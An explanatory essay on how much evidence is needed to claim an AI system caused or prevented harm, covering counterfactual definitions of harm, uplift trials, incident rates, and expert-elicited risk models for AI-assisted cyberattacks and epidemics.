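# How much evidence is needed to say that an AI system caused or prevented harm

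## What it means to say an AI system caused or prevented harm

To say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or prevented harm is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. Nobody observes what would have happened, so whoever makes the claim has to estimate it from experiments, accident records, models or judgement. People disagree about how good the estimate must be before anyone should believe it or act on it.

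*Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (ABC7, 2026) describes footage that Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the driverless-car company Waymo, posted online. An out-of-control car hits the freeway wall and stops in the middle of the road, and an approaching Waymo taxi steers around it. The video shows that the taxi avoided a crash. Saying that the driving system prevented one also implies that a different driver in the same lane would have hit the wreck, which the video cannot show. Presumably some drivers would have hit it and others would have steered around it too.

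The other example is an attack on New Year's Day 2025, when Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He died by suicide at the scene, and seven other people had minor injuries, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped plan Tesla cybertruck attack, police say*. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about explosives. International Business Times, in *Cybertruck Attack On Trump Hotel Was Planned Using ChatGPT*, quoted the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, calling this a "game changer", and OpenAI replying that the chatbot had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings. Both statements can be true, since McMahill was talking about what Livelsberger used and OpenAI about what he could have used instead. Whether ChatGPT made the attack easier depends on how he would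 have fared with a search engine and a library, which police files don't record. OpenAI responded similarly to a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*.

### Measuring the difference

A system's effect is the difference between the situation with the system and the situation without it, which is called the baseline. An estimate of that difference is called a counterfactual estimate. The invented figures below show the arithmetic.

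| Group | Users | Harms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 1,000 | 3 | 3 per 1,000 |
| Without the system | 1,000 | 2 | 2 per 1,000 |

Suppose the rate of harm is 3 per 1,000 users with an AI system and 2 per 1,000 without it. The difference is 1 harm per 1,000 users. The risk ratio, which is the rate with the system divided by the rate without it, is 1.5. A ratio above 1 points to added harm, and a ratio below 1 points to prevented harm. If the rates were 3 and 2 per million, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the system would add one harm per million users.

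Misuse researchers more often speak of uplift, the change in what people can achieve when they have the AI system. Uplift can also be expressed as a difference or a ratio. If 20% of novices finish a laboratory task without a chatbot and 30% finish it with one, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. Marginal risk is narrower and refers to the risk a system adds to what existing tools already make possible. OpenAI's reply about Las Vegas in effect claims that the marginal risk was small, because the baseline already included the internet.

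Any claim that an AI system caused or prevented harm needs a measure of exposure, meaning the number of miles, users or uses over which the harms were counted. For example, the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, heard of more than 30 attacks worldwide, with over 70 deaths, in which the attackers had used AI tools. This figure comes from HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a page on a news aggregator and so a weak source, but the exact total matters less here than the form of the evidence. The count doesn't show how many people used the tools. Brian Fishman of OpenAI told the inquiry that the number was unsurprising, since ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. The count also lacks a baseline, since it includes attacks that would have happened anyway.

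Even a proper rate is subject to chance error, which researchers usually express as a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. With only 1,000 users in each group, the interval around the table's ratio of 1.5 runs from about 0.25 to 9 by the standard approximation, so the system could be removing three quarters of the harm or multiplying it ninefold. With 100,000 users in each group and the same rates (300 harms against 200), the interval shrinks to roughly 1.25 to 1.8.

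A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the people who chose to use the system were already more reckless than those who didn't, a larger sample would narrow the interval but leave that bias in place. An uplift trial addresses this by randomly assigning people to work with or without the system.

### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

The measures above rely on a shared understanding of what counts as harming someone, but philosophers have found harm hard to define. The most common definition is the counterfactual comparative account, which Carlson (2018) gives in its standard form: an act or event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. It benefits her overall if and only if she would have been worse off, on balance, without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes the comparison with the closest possible world, meaning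 the course of events without the act that is most like the real one.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a quantity that a machine could calculate. They start from a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. To measure the harm in a given case, they infer the background conditions from what actually happened, replace the act with a chosen default act, and run the equations again. The harm is how much better the person would have done under the default, and if she would have done worse, the difference is a benefit. When the rerun allows several possible outcomes, they average over them.

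Their main example shows what this adds to a comparison of rates. Half the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. Counting survivors in a trial could never distinguish the two treatments, however many patients enrolled. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own. They make up half of the 20% it kills, or 10% of all patients. Treatment 2 offsets these deaths by saving more patients who would otherwise have died (40% of all patients, compared with 30% for treatment 1). Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the net effect, which here is 30 percentage points for both treatments.

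The invented table has the same ambiguity. One extra harm per 1,000 users may mean that the system harmed one person and affected nobody else, or that it harmed three people and prevented harm to two others.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern sought a definition that separates harming people from failing to help them. On the simple account, someone who decides to keep a set of golf clubs he had meant to give to a friend has harmed the friend. (Hanna accepts this result, but thinks the harm is small.) Beckers and colleagues add a default level of well-being. An act harms a person only if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative outcome would have been better for her. They leave the choice of level open, which they consider an advantage because it shows where people disagree. Suppose an AI system that reads brain scans better than doctors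 do overall misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Even if the family and the hospital agree on every medical fact, the family may compare the outcome with what a doctor would probably have found, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the more accurate reader.

A further condition deals with acts that prevent something worse. In another example, a driverless car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. It is built to give its passenger, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence instead and injures him slightly. If the only alternative was to carry on and crash, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since he would have fared worse otherwise. Bob says that with a warning he could have steered clear. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.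 The result depends on which alternatives the model includes, and the definition does not settle that. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends the approach to measure how much harm occurred.

### When something else would have done the same harm

The counterfactual account has a well-known problem with cases where a second cause would have been enough to produce the same outcome. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so on the simple account the bombing did not harm them, a conclusion hardly anyone will accept. Petersson (2018) gives a milder example, in which two referees both reject a paper when one rejection would have been enough, and each can truthfully say his report made no difference. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of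 Harm and the Preemption Problem*, notes that the problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the account, and even the notion of harm, but he defends a repaired version of the account.

Both formal definitions can handle cases where the harm would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues test for causation by removing the act while holding certain other facts as they actually were. If a bomb kills refugees whom rebels would otherwise have killed, the test can hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees then live if the bomb is removed, so the bombing caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues instead let the analyst choose which causal routes to count. In their example, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so. Alice's total effect on Bob is nil, but her direct effect, which leaves out the fact that she forestalled Eve, is the loss of his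 property.

Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of routes lets the analyst tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that no single formula can work, and offer two cases as evidence. In one, a thief takes $1 from a man and so stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The equations are identical, but most people would say that the thief harmed the man and would hesitate to say that the shooter harmed the captive. The two cases suggest that the equations alone cannot settle every case, and that analysts have to say which question they are asking.

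Suppose an attacker gets instructions from a chatbot but would otherwise have found them through a search engine ten minutes later. The chatbot's marginal risk is then close to zero, which is the right figure for deciding whether withholding the chatbot would have saved anyone. The test that Beckers and colleagues use would still count the chatbot as a cause of the attack, because the attacker did not in fact use the search engine. A company can therefore be correct that its product made no difference to the number of victims without having shown that the product played no part in harming them.

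### Populations, single injuries and forecasts

Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. A claim about a past effect on a population requires two comparable rates and enough exposure, such as miles driven. For example, researchers can show that driverless taxis had fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers last year without knowing which crashes the taxis prevented.

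Whether an AI system caused or prevented a particular injury depends on what would have happened otherwise, so a baseline for comparison has to be chosen before the evidence can answer the question. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo, in *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026), stated that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company also cited a peer-reviewed model estimating that a human driver would have hit the child at around 14 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). Federal investigators have since confirmed in preliminary findings that the car detected the child and braked heavily, as Santa Monica Next reported in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026). The 14 mph figure,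 however, describes a hypothetical driver. The car hurt the child, or at least hit her, if the baseline is an empty road, but it reduced the impact if the baseline is the modelled driver.

As the two treatments show, rates alone are not enough to tell whether an AI system caused a particular harm. They can at most help to bound the probability of causation, the chance that the harm would not have happened without the system. Estimating a rate also takes more than one case. However clearly someone traced the planning of the Las Vegas bombing, that would not show how many attacks chatbots add in a year.

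A forecast of future harm, such as a claim that releasing a new model will lead to more attacks, requires still more evidence. Richens and colleagues calculate expected harm before an act by averaging over its possible outcomes, which requires knowing how likely each outcome is. For a new model, that means estimating how many people will try to misuse it, how much it will help them and what other tools they will have by then. Past data can inform these estimates but not determine them.

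### Believing a claim and acting on it

A person can sensibly act on a claim without accepting it as true. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would remove the whole risk of a $200 million loss. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. A developer who puts the probability at 5% should buy it, even though she thinks the loss probably won't happen. A person can also accept a claim and reasonably not act on it. For example, a regulator may accept that a system causes one extra harm per 1,000 users but leave it on the market because its benefits are larger.

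The standard of evidence is the degree of certainty a claim must reach before people accept it or act on it. Disputes over this standard often fail to separate accepting a claim from acting on it. Four views are common. Under the first, only a measured difference counts, either from a trial or from rates based on enough exposure. Under the second, an estimate built on assumptions also counts if the people who made it state those assumptions openly enough for others to check and change them. Under the third, the standard should depend on the stakes, so fairly weak evidence can justify precautions against a catastrophe. The fourth is the standard civil courts generally use, which is that the defendant's conduct or product more likely than not caused the injury.

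## The case for accepting only measured differences

On the strictest of the four views, a claim that an AI system caused or prevented harm carries weight only once somebody has measured a difference against a stated baseline. Until then, the claim is a hypothesis that may be well worth investigating, but nobody should cite it as a finding.

The main argument for accepting only measured differences is that a story about AI and harm can be true in every detail even when the AI had no effect, as when an attacker would have done just as well with a search engine. Reading the chat log won't reveal how the attacker would have done without the AI. The people telling the story also often have a motive to believe it, whether they make the product or campaign against it.

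Even claims based on data often fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, cites large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences in which only about half of published claims held up when other teams collected new data. Effects in the repeat studies were typically less than half the original size. Claims that nobody has tested presumably deserve even less trust.

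This view requires measurement for claims of safety as well as claims of harm. "This model adds no risk" is a claim about a difference, and so, in effect, was OpenAI's reply after the Las Vegas bombing. Like claims of harm, both are hypotheses until someone measures the difference.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out what a proper comparison would involve for open-weight models. These are models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, so the developer can neither monitor their use nor take them back. The researchers wanted to know the marginal risk of such models compared with closed models and older tools such as web search. They adapted a method that computer-security specialists use to describe threats. Applied to spear-phishing, which means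 scam emails tailored to the victim, its six steps go roughly like this:

1. Name the threat and the attacker. Here, low-skilled scammers use a model to write their emails.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models, meaning how common and how costly these scams already are.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, for instance that the model's emails get past those filters more often than the scammers' own.
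5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with filters that use AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as the assumption that writing the emails was what held scammers back.

Kapoor and colleagues then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the steps. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The table gives their ratings for the fourth step, which requires evidence of the added risk.

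| Kind of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | None | Whether the emails get past existing defences |
| Malware | None | Comparison with web search or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Whether cheaper content has any effect, and what spreading it costs |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models and other tools |
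| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Nothing |

A study with a gap cannot show on its own that open models increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that the gap does not make the study wrong.

As a baseline, the one complete study found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and explained why watermarks do little when users can disable them. The study did not include a trial, which would have been unethical, or measure how much abuse material there would have been without open models. Because the framework still counts the study as complete, it is somewhat more lenient than the strict view.

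Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments. They judged that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person, and there were already known victims. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years and the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. A strict reader should object that knowing of no misuse is different from having measured how much there is. In judging this risk low, the researchers also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

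The framework's creators acknowledge that it covers only known threats and provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against the benefits. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take over.

### The evidence since 2024

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reached a similar position in 2024. It concluded that the evidence on open-weight models was not sufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the federal government collect evidence about the models, evaluate it against thresholds of concern and then possibly act. Critics of the strict view emphasize that waiting for proof is also a choice, because the models remain available in the meantime.

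Both documents are now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues used examples from models such as Llama 2, and their low rating for vulnerability searches applies to the tools of early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so open-weight models can now do much of what only closed models could do recently.

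Researchers have also run more trials. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their results range from no detectable effect to a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy.

Most evaluations of open-weight models still don't compare them systematically with a baseline of existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats the risk that open-weight models add as unclear, but it cites Kapoor and colleagues for this, so it is not really a new assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time. Someone who compares each release only with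 the one before would miss the total.

### What the 2026 guidelines require of a trial

If only measured differences count, much depends on what makes a measurement good. The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials start from five principles, four of them long familiar in the social sciences:

- Construct validity: the trial measures the ability in question and not just a convenient proxy such as speed.
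- Internal validity: access to the AI system, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups.
- External validity: the result extends to the people, tasks and settings that the researchers name.
- Statistical conclusion validity: the data are precise enough to support the claim.
- Transparency, repeatability and verification: outsiders can see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it.

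These lead to 33 guidelines. For example, researchers should register their plan before they collect data, give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing.

The guidelines also include a template for a well-scoped claim. In the invented laboratory task from earlier, 20% of novices finish without a chatbot and 30% finish with one. If each group had 290 novices, the claim would be that, among novices, access to the chatbot raised completion by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 17) compared with internet search alone, over one week. The claim would also say that more evidence is needed to extend the result to experts or other tasks. Anyone who cannot fill in the comparison or the interval is probably claiming too much.

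The guideline that departs most from common practice sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. The p-value, which must fall below this level, is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the system had no effect. In repeated trials of a system with no effect, about 1 in 20 would pass at 0.05 and 1 in 200 at 0.005.

The significance threshold can change how far a reader should trust a positive result. Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials, the system has a real effect in 100 of them, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. They will find about 80 real effects. At a threshold of 0.05, they will also report about 45 effects that don't exist (5% of the other 900), so more than a third of their positive results will be wrong. At 0.005, they will report only four or five effects that don't exist,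 about 5% of their positive results.

The stricter level needs more participants. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 30%, researchers need about 290 people per group at the 0.05 level and about 490 at 0.005. If they use 290 at the stricter level, their chance falls to about 50%. In a trial about help with a weapon, missing a real effect may well be a worse mistake than reporting a false one.

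The guidelines soften the rule in two ways. Researchers are to treat p-values as a scale from suggestive to very strong evidence, so a p-value above 0.005 still counts as some evidence. They may also use a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

Some researchers would drop significance tests here. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which came out of an attempt to put volunteers through a laboratory protocol, concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It recommends a rich description of how the AI system changes what people do. Such a description can help explain an effect, and the 2026 guidelines call for qualitative data too, but it cannot establish how large the effect is.

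The guidelines are only a proposal. No systematic community review or pilot has tested them yet, and nobody has shown that following them improves research.

### Changing models and leaky control groups

Most existing trials are too small to meet this standard. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 studies, six of them on biology. The median study had 110 participants. If a randomised controlled trial (RCT) had 55 people in each group and a 20% success rate in the laboratory task without the chatbot, the rate with it would have to reach about 44% for researchers to detect the difference reliably at the usual significance level, or about 52% at 0.005. A trial of that size could easily find "no significant uplift" even if the chatbot helped a good deal.

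The practitioners also described problems that drug trials rarely have. A drug normally stays the same during a trial, but a developer can change a model without telling anyone. One practitioner, preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants, the trial's result is still valid, though it applies to a changing product. If only some participants get the update, the researchers no longer know which system they are testing.

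Control groups are also hard to keep away from AI. Someone in the control group of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, but someone told to use only the internet can open a chatbot on a phone. If a fifth of the control group in the laboratory task did so and got the full benefit, 22% of the group would finish instead of 20%, and the measured gain would shrink from 10 points to 8. This cheating makes the AI system look less useful than it is, so a result of "no uplift" can be falsely reassuring when some of the control group cheated.

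The practitioners suggested remedies for both problems. Developers could guarantee a fixed version of the model during the study. Researchers could monitor the control group, hand out laptops that block AI sites, or let participants admit to cheating without penalty at the end and then exclude their data. The fixed version seems the hardest to get, since it depends on the company whose product is being tested.

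### Incident counts without exposure

Evidence is easier to get from databases of AI incidents, which now hold thousands of documented harms. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that nobody can interpret such a count without knowing the exposure, which he calls the denominator. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or twice as many people may be using the systems. A regulator should respond differently to each of these, but can't tell them apart from the count alone.

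Santoro makes an exception for driverless cars because regulators can obtain both the number of crashes and the miles driven. There is no register of how many deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) people produce, and no agreement on whether to count the files, the viewers or the occasions for fraud. Nearly all of the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI has influenced.

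In healthcare, the measured rate of harm depends heavily on what counts as an exposure. Santoro considers three options: every output the model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is running. Suppose a hospital records 10 bad outcomes in a year, with 100,000 outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 encounters. The same 10 outcomes then give a rate of 0.1 per 1,000 outputs, 2 per 1,000 decisions or 10 per 1,000 encounters. Better record-keeping could make the rate per decision measurable, but most electronic records don't yet flag the decisions that AI informed.

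Even an accurate rate of bad outcomes would not be enough under the strict view, because it lacks a baseline. As Santoro says, finding out whether AI caused the bad outcomes would require a comparison with care that did not use it. A hospital that used AI mainly for its sickest patients would have a high rate of bad outcomes even if the system worked well.

### Catastrophes and late results

The view is hardest to defend when the harm is a catastrophe. Researchers can't give a chatbot to half of a group of would-be terrorists and measure the harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists ethical limits on such "live-fire" trials among the obstacles to measuring misuse, and recommends proxy tasks that researchers have checked for similarity to the real thing. People who hold the strict view can likewise reply that a catastrophe would take several steps, many of which researchers can test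 safely. If novices with a chatbot do no better at harmless laboratory work than novices without one, the claim that a chatbot would help them cause a catastrophe loses much of its support.

This reply is limited because the participants are students or professionals, not attackers, and one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule it out on others. Whether better laboratory work leads to more deaths also remains unmeasured. Supporters of the view can add that their standard governs what people should believe, and that a developer may still pay for a safeguard against an unproven risk. That is consistent, but deciding how much to spend on the safeguard requires the kind of estimate the view was meant to exclude.

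A different objection is that results arrive too late. Paskov and colleagues note that a rigorous study of long tasks can take months or years. By the end, the developer may have replaced the model and users may have become better at working with AI. Researchers can't just rerun the study on the new model, as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit new people. The delay matters more now that open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones. A year-long trial might not show that a closed model is dangerous until people can already download a similar one, which no one can recall.

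Defenders of measurement say that shared libraries of test tasks would make studies quicker to set up. Developers often release a product to some users before others, and one practitioner thought this could provide a comparison group at little extra cost. When a question changes faster than any study can answer it, Paskov and colleagues recommend combining trials with scenarios and forecasts, so they in effect accept that measurement alone won't always be enough.

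A finding of uplift also stays useful longer than a finding of no uplift. If a trial found that last year's model helped novices, this year's more capable model probably helps them at least as much, unless the developer has added safeguards. But if the trial found no uplift, that result can't rule out that the newer model helps.

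## The case for estimating from stated assumptions

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a new model before a trial of it can finish. She will rely on some idea of how much harm the model could add, even if she never puts a number on it. If she decides that the $1 million safeguard from earlier is too expensive, she is acting as if the chance of the $200 million loss were below 0.5%. On the second view, she should write that figure down with her reasons, so that other people can look for mistakes.

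The argument is strongest for harms that are rare or new, because they have left no record to calculate a rate from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concludes that early models of AI risk must therefore rely heavily on expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses this method to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

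Supporters also think written estimates would improve on what AI companies do now. Most developers use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that these thresholds don't measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. They also argue that published numbers let experts find where they disagree. Two experts who call a risk "serious" and "manageable" may or may not disagree, but if one expects 50 attacks a year and the other 500, they can compare their inputs to find the one responsible for the difference.

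### Building a model of a ransomware attack

Murray and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation SaferAI, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. They first sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, then kept the combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to get worse with AI. The nine scenarios range from an amateur sending scam emails to one state spying on another.

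In the one scenario published in full as an example, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The group copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, threatening to publish what it stole.

The next step is to split the scenario into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Their product is the expected loss per year. The researchers also split the chance of success into stages of the attack, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. In the model, an attack fails if any stage fails. Each stage's probability is the chance that attackers who got through the previous stage also get through this one, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that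 the whole attack works.

The researchers then estimated values for the baseline, a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They used past cases and reports from police and industry, and an outside expert reviewed each model. The low and high values below are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the researchers thought there was about a 90% chance that the true value lay between them.

| Baseline input | Low | Most likely | High |
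|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather sensitive files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Stay in contact with the malicious code | 80% | 90% | 100% |
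| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the originals | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

With the most likely values, ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year. About 6% of these, or roughly 130, succeed in encrypting the files, and about 40 victims pay.

### Checking the inputs

Many of these inputs are guesses, but the researchers show how they arrived at them. To estimate the number of groups, they assumed there were 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They also assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, and that 40% of those both stole and encrypted files. About 29% of ransomware attacks start from a software flaw, which leaves roughly ten groups.

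Stating the assumptions lets anyone challenge a step in the estimate. The sources disagreed widely about what share of attacks combine theft with encryption, and the researchers chose 40% because it came from the most directly usable source. A critic who thinks 80% is closer would get about 19 groups and an expected loss almost twice as large.

The number of attempts can be challenged for a different reason. One of the three calculations behind it started from the number of successful attacks per criminal and assumed that 10% of attempts succeed, which gave 350 attempts per group. With the 6% that the table implies, the same calculation gives about 550, above the researchers' own high value of 500. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the model, but nobody could have found it if the researchers had only rated the risk "moderate".

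Better data would improve estimates more than better methods of calculation. Criminals rarely disclose their failed attempts, and victims often don't report attacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, also notes that missing baseline data is a problem even when AI only adds to an existing risk.

### Adding AI and combining the estimates

To estimate AI's effect, the researchers linked each input to performance on one of two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts estimated what each input would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

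The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every input and level of difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers online and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which dates from 1963 and relies on repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled discussion, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). The process is slow, since the ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert.

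Suppose the experts thought an AI system would raise the chance of breaking in from 60% to 75% and the number of groups from 10 to 15 (all invented figures). The chance of a successful attack would be 1.25 times the baseline, which the researchers call efficacy uplift, and the number of attempts would be 1.5 times the baseline, which they call volume uplift. Together these would raise successful attacks from about 130 to about 240.

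But multiplying best guesses can mislead, because many of the ranges are lopsided. For example, if 1 and 40 groups were hard limits, the researchers' formula would put the average at 13.5 groups rather than the best guess of 10. They therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times shows how likely different levels of loss are, given what the experts believe. Drawing every input from the same expert keeps a pessimist's answers together instead of blending them with an optimist's.

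### What the nine cyber models found

With the AI systems of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The relative increase was largest for amateurs sending scam emails. If AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, losses would be significantly higher still. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so in these models AI appears to help attackers both attack more often and do more with each attack.

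Much of this relies on simulated experts, because the human panel covered only the ransomware scenario in the table. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. When both groups estimated the same scenario, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of groups, the language model's answers were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

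The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, or the humans may have been too pessimistic. Nobody has the outcome data to settle the question. The human panel also made mistakes. One expert gave an AI-assisted attack a value one-third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

Expected losses fell below the baseline in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. These two results don't establish that AI protects large companies. The simulated experts did argue that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same.

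Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative rather than a forecast, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results useful for comparing risks, which seems generous because the choice of estimator can affect the results more than the choice of scenario. They also don't claim to estimate total cyber risk. In their models, they count only economic damage, leave out entirely new kinds of attack and assume that defenders don't adapt.

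When a new AI system comes out, anyone can enter its benchmark scores into the models and get a new estimate, whereas a new trial would have to recruit more people. This stops working once AI systems can solve all the benchmark tasks, because the scores can't reflect further progress. Independent checks are also scarce so far. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, found only a few publications that provide methods for this kind of work, and SaferAI's are prominent among them.

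### Forecasting an AI-assisted epidemic

Another approach is to skip the stages and ask people for the final probability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs) gained certain abilities.

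The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if LLMs had several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That is a risk ratio of 5 and a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the difference would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate fell to about 0.4% if developers protected closed models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

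The experts' forecasts of AI progress were poor. Most of them didn't expect LLMs to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. By the experts' own reasoning, then, the higher risk estimate may already have applied, at least in part. But those who thought this ability was far off may have imagined it arriving when AI in general was much better, and would have given a lower estimate for a model like o3.

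The experts were judging how likely an epidemic would be in a world where LLMs had these abilities. Such a world could differ in other ways, such as having cheaper laboratory equipment, so the difference between 0.3% and 1.5% is not quite a counterfactual estimate either. The figures summarise what informed people believed rather than any observed uplift. Because they give only the end result, a critic has less to check than in the ransomware model.

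### Pricing AI disasters as insurers price terrorism

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to collect estimates from people who price risks for a living. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his co-authors model their proposal on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under that program, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

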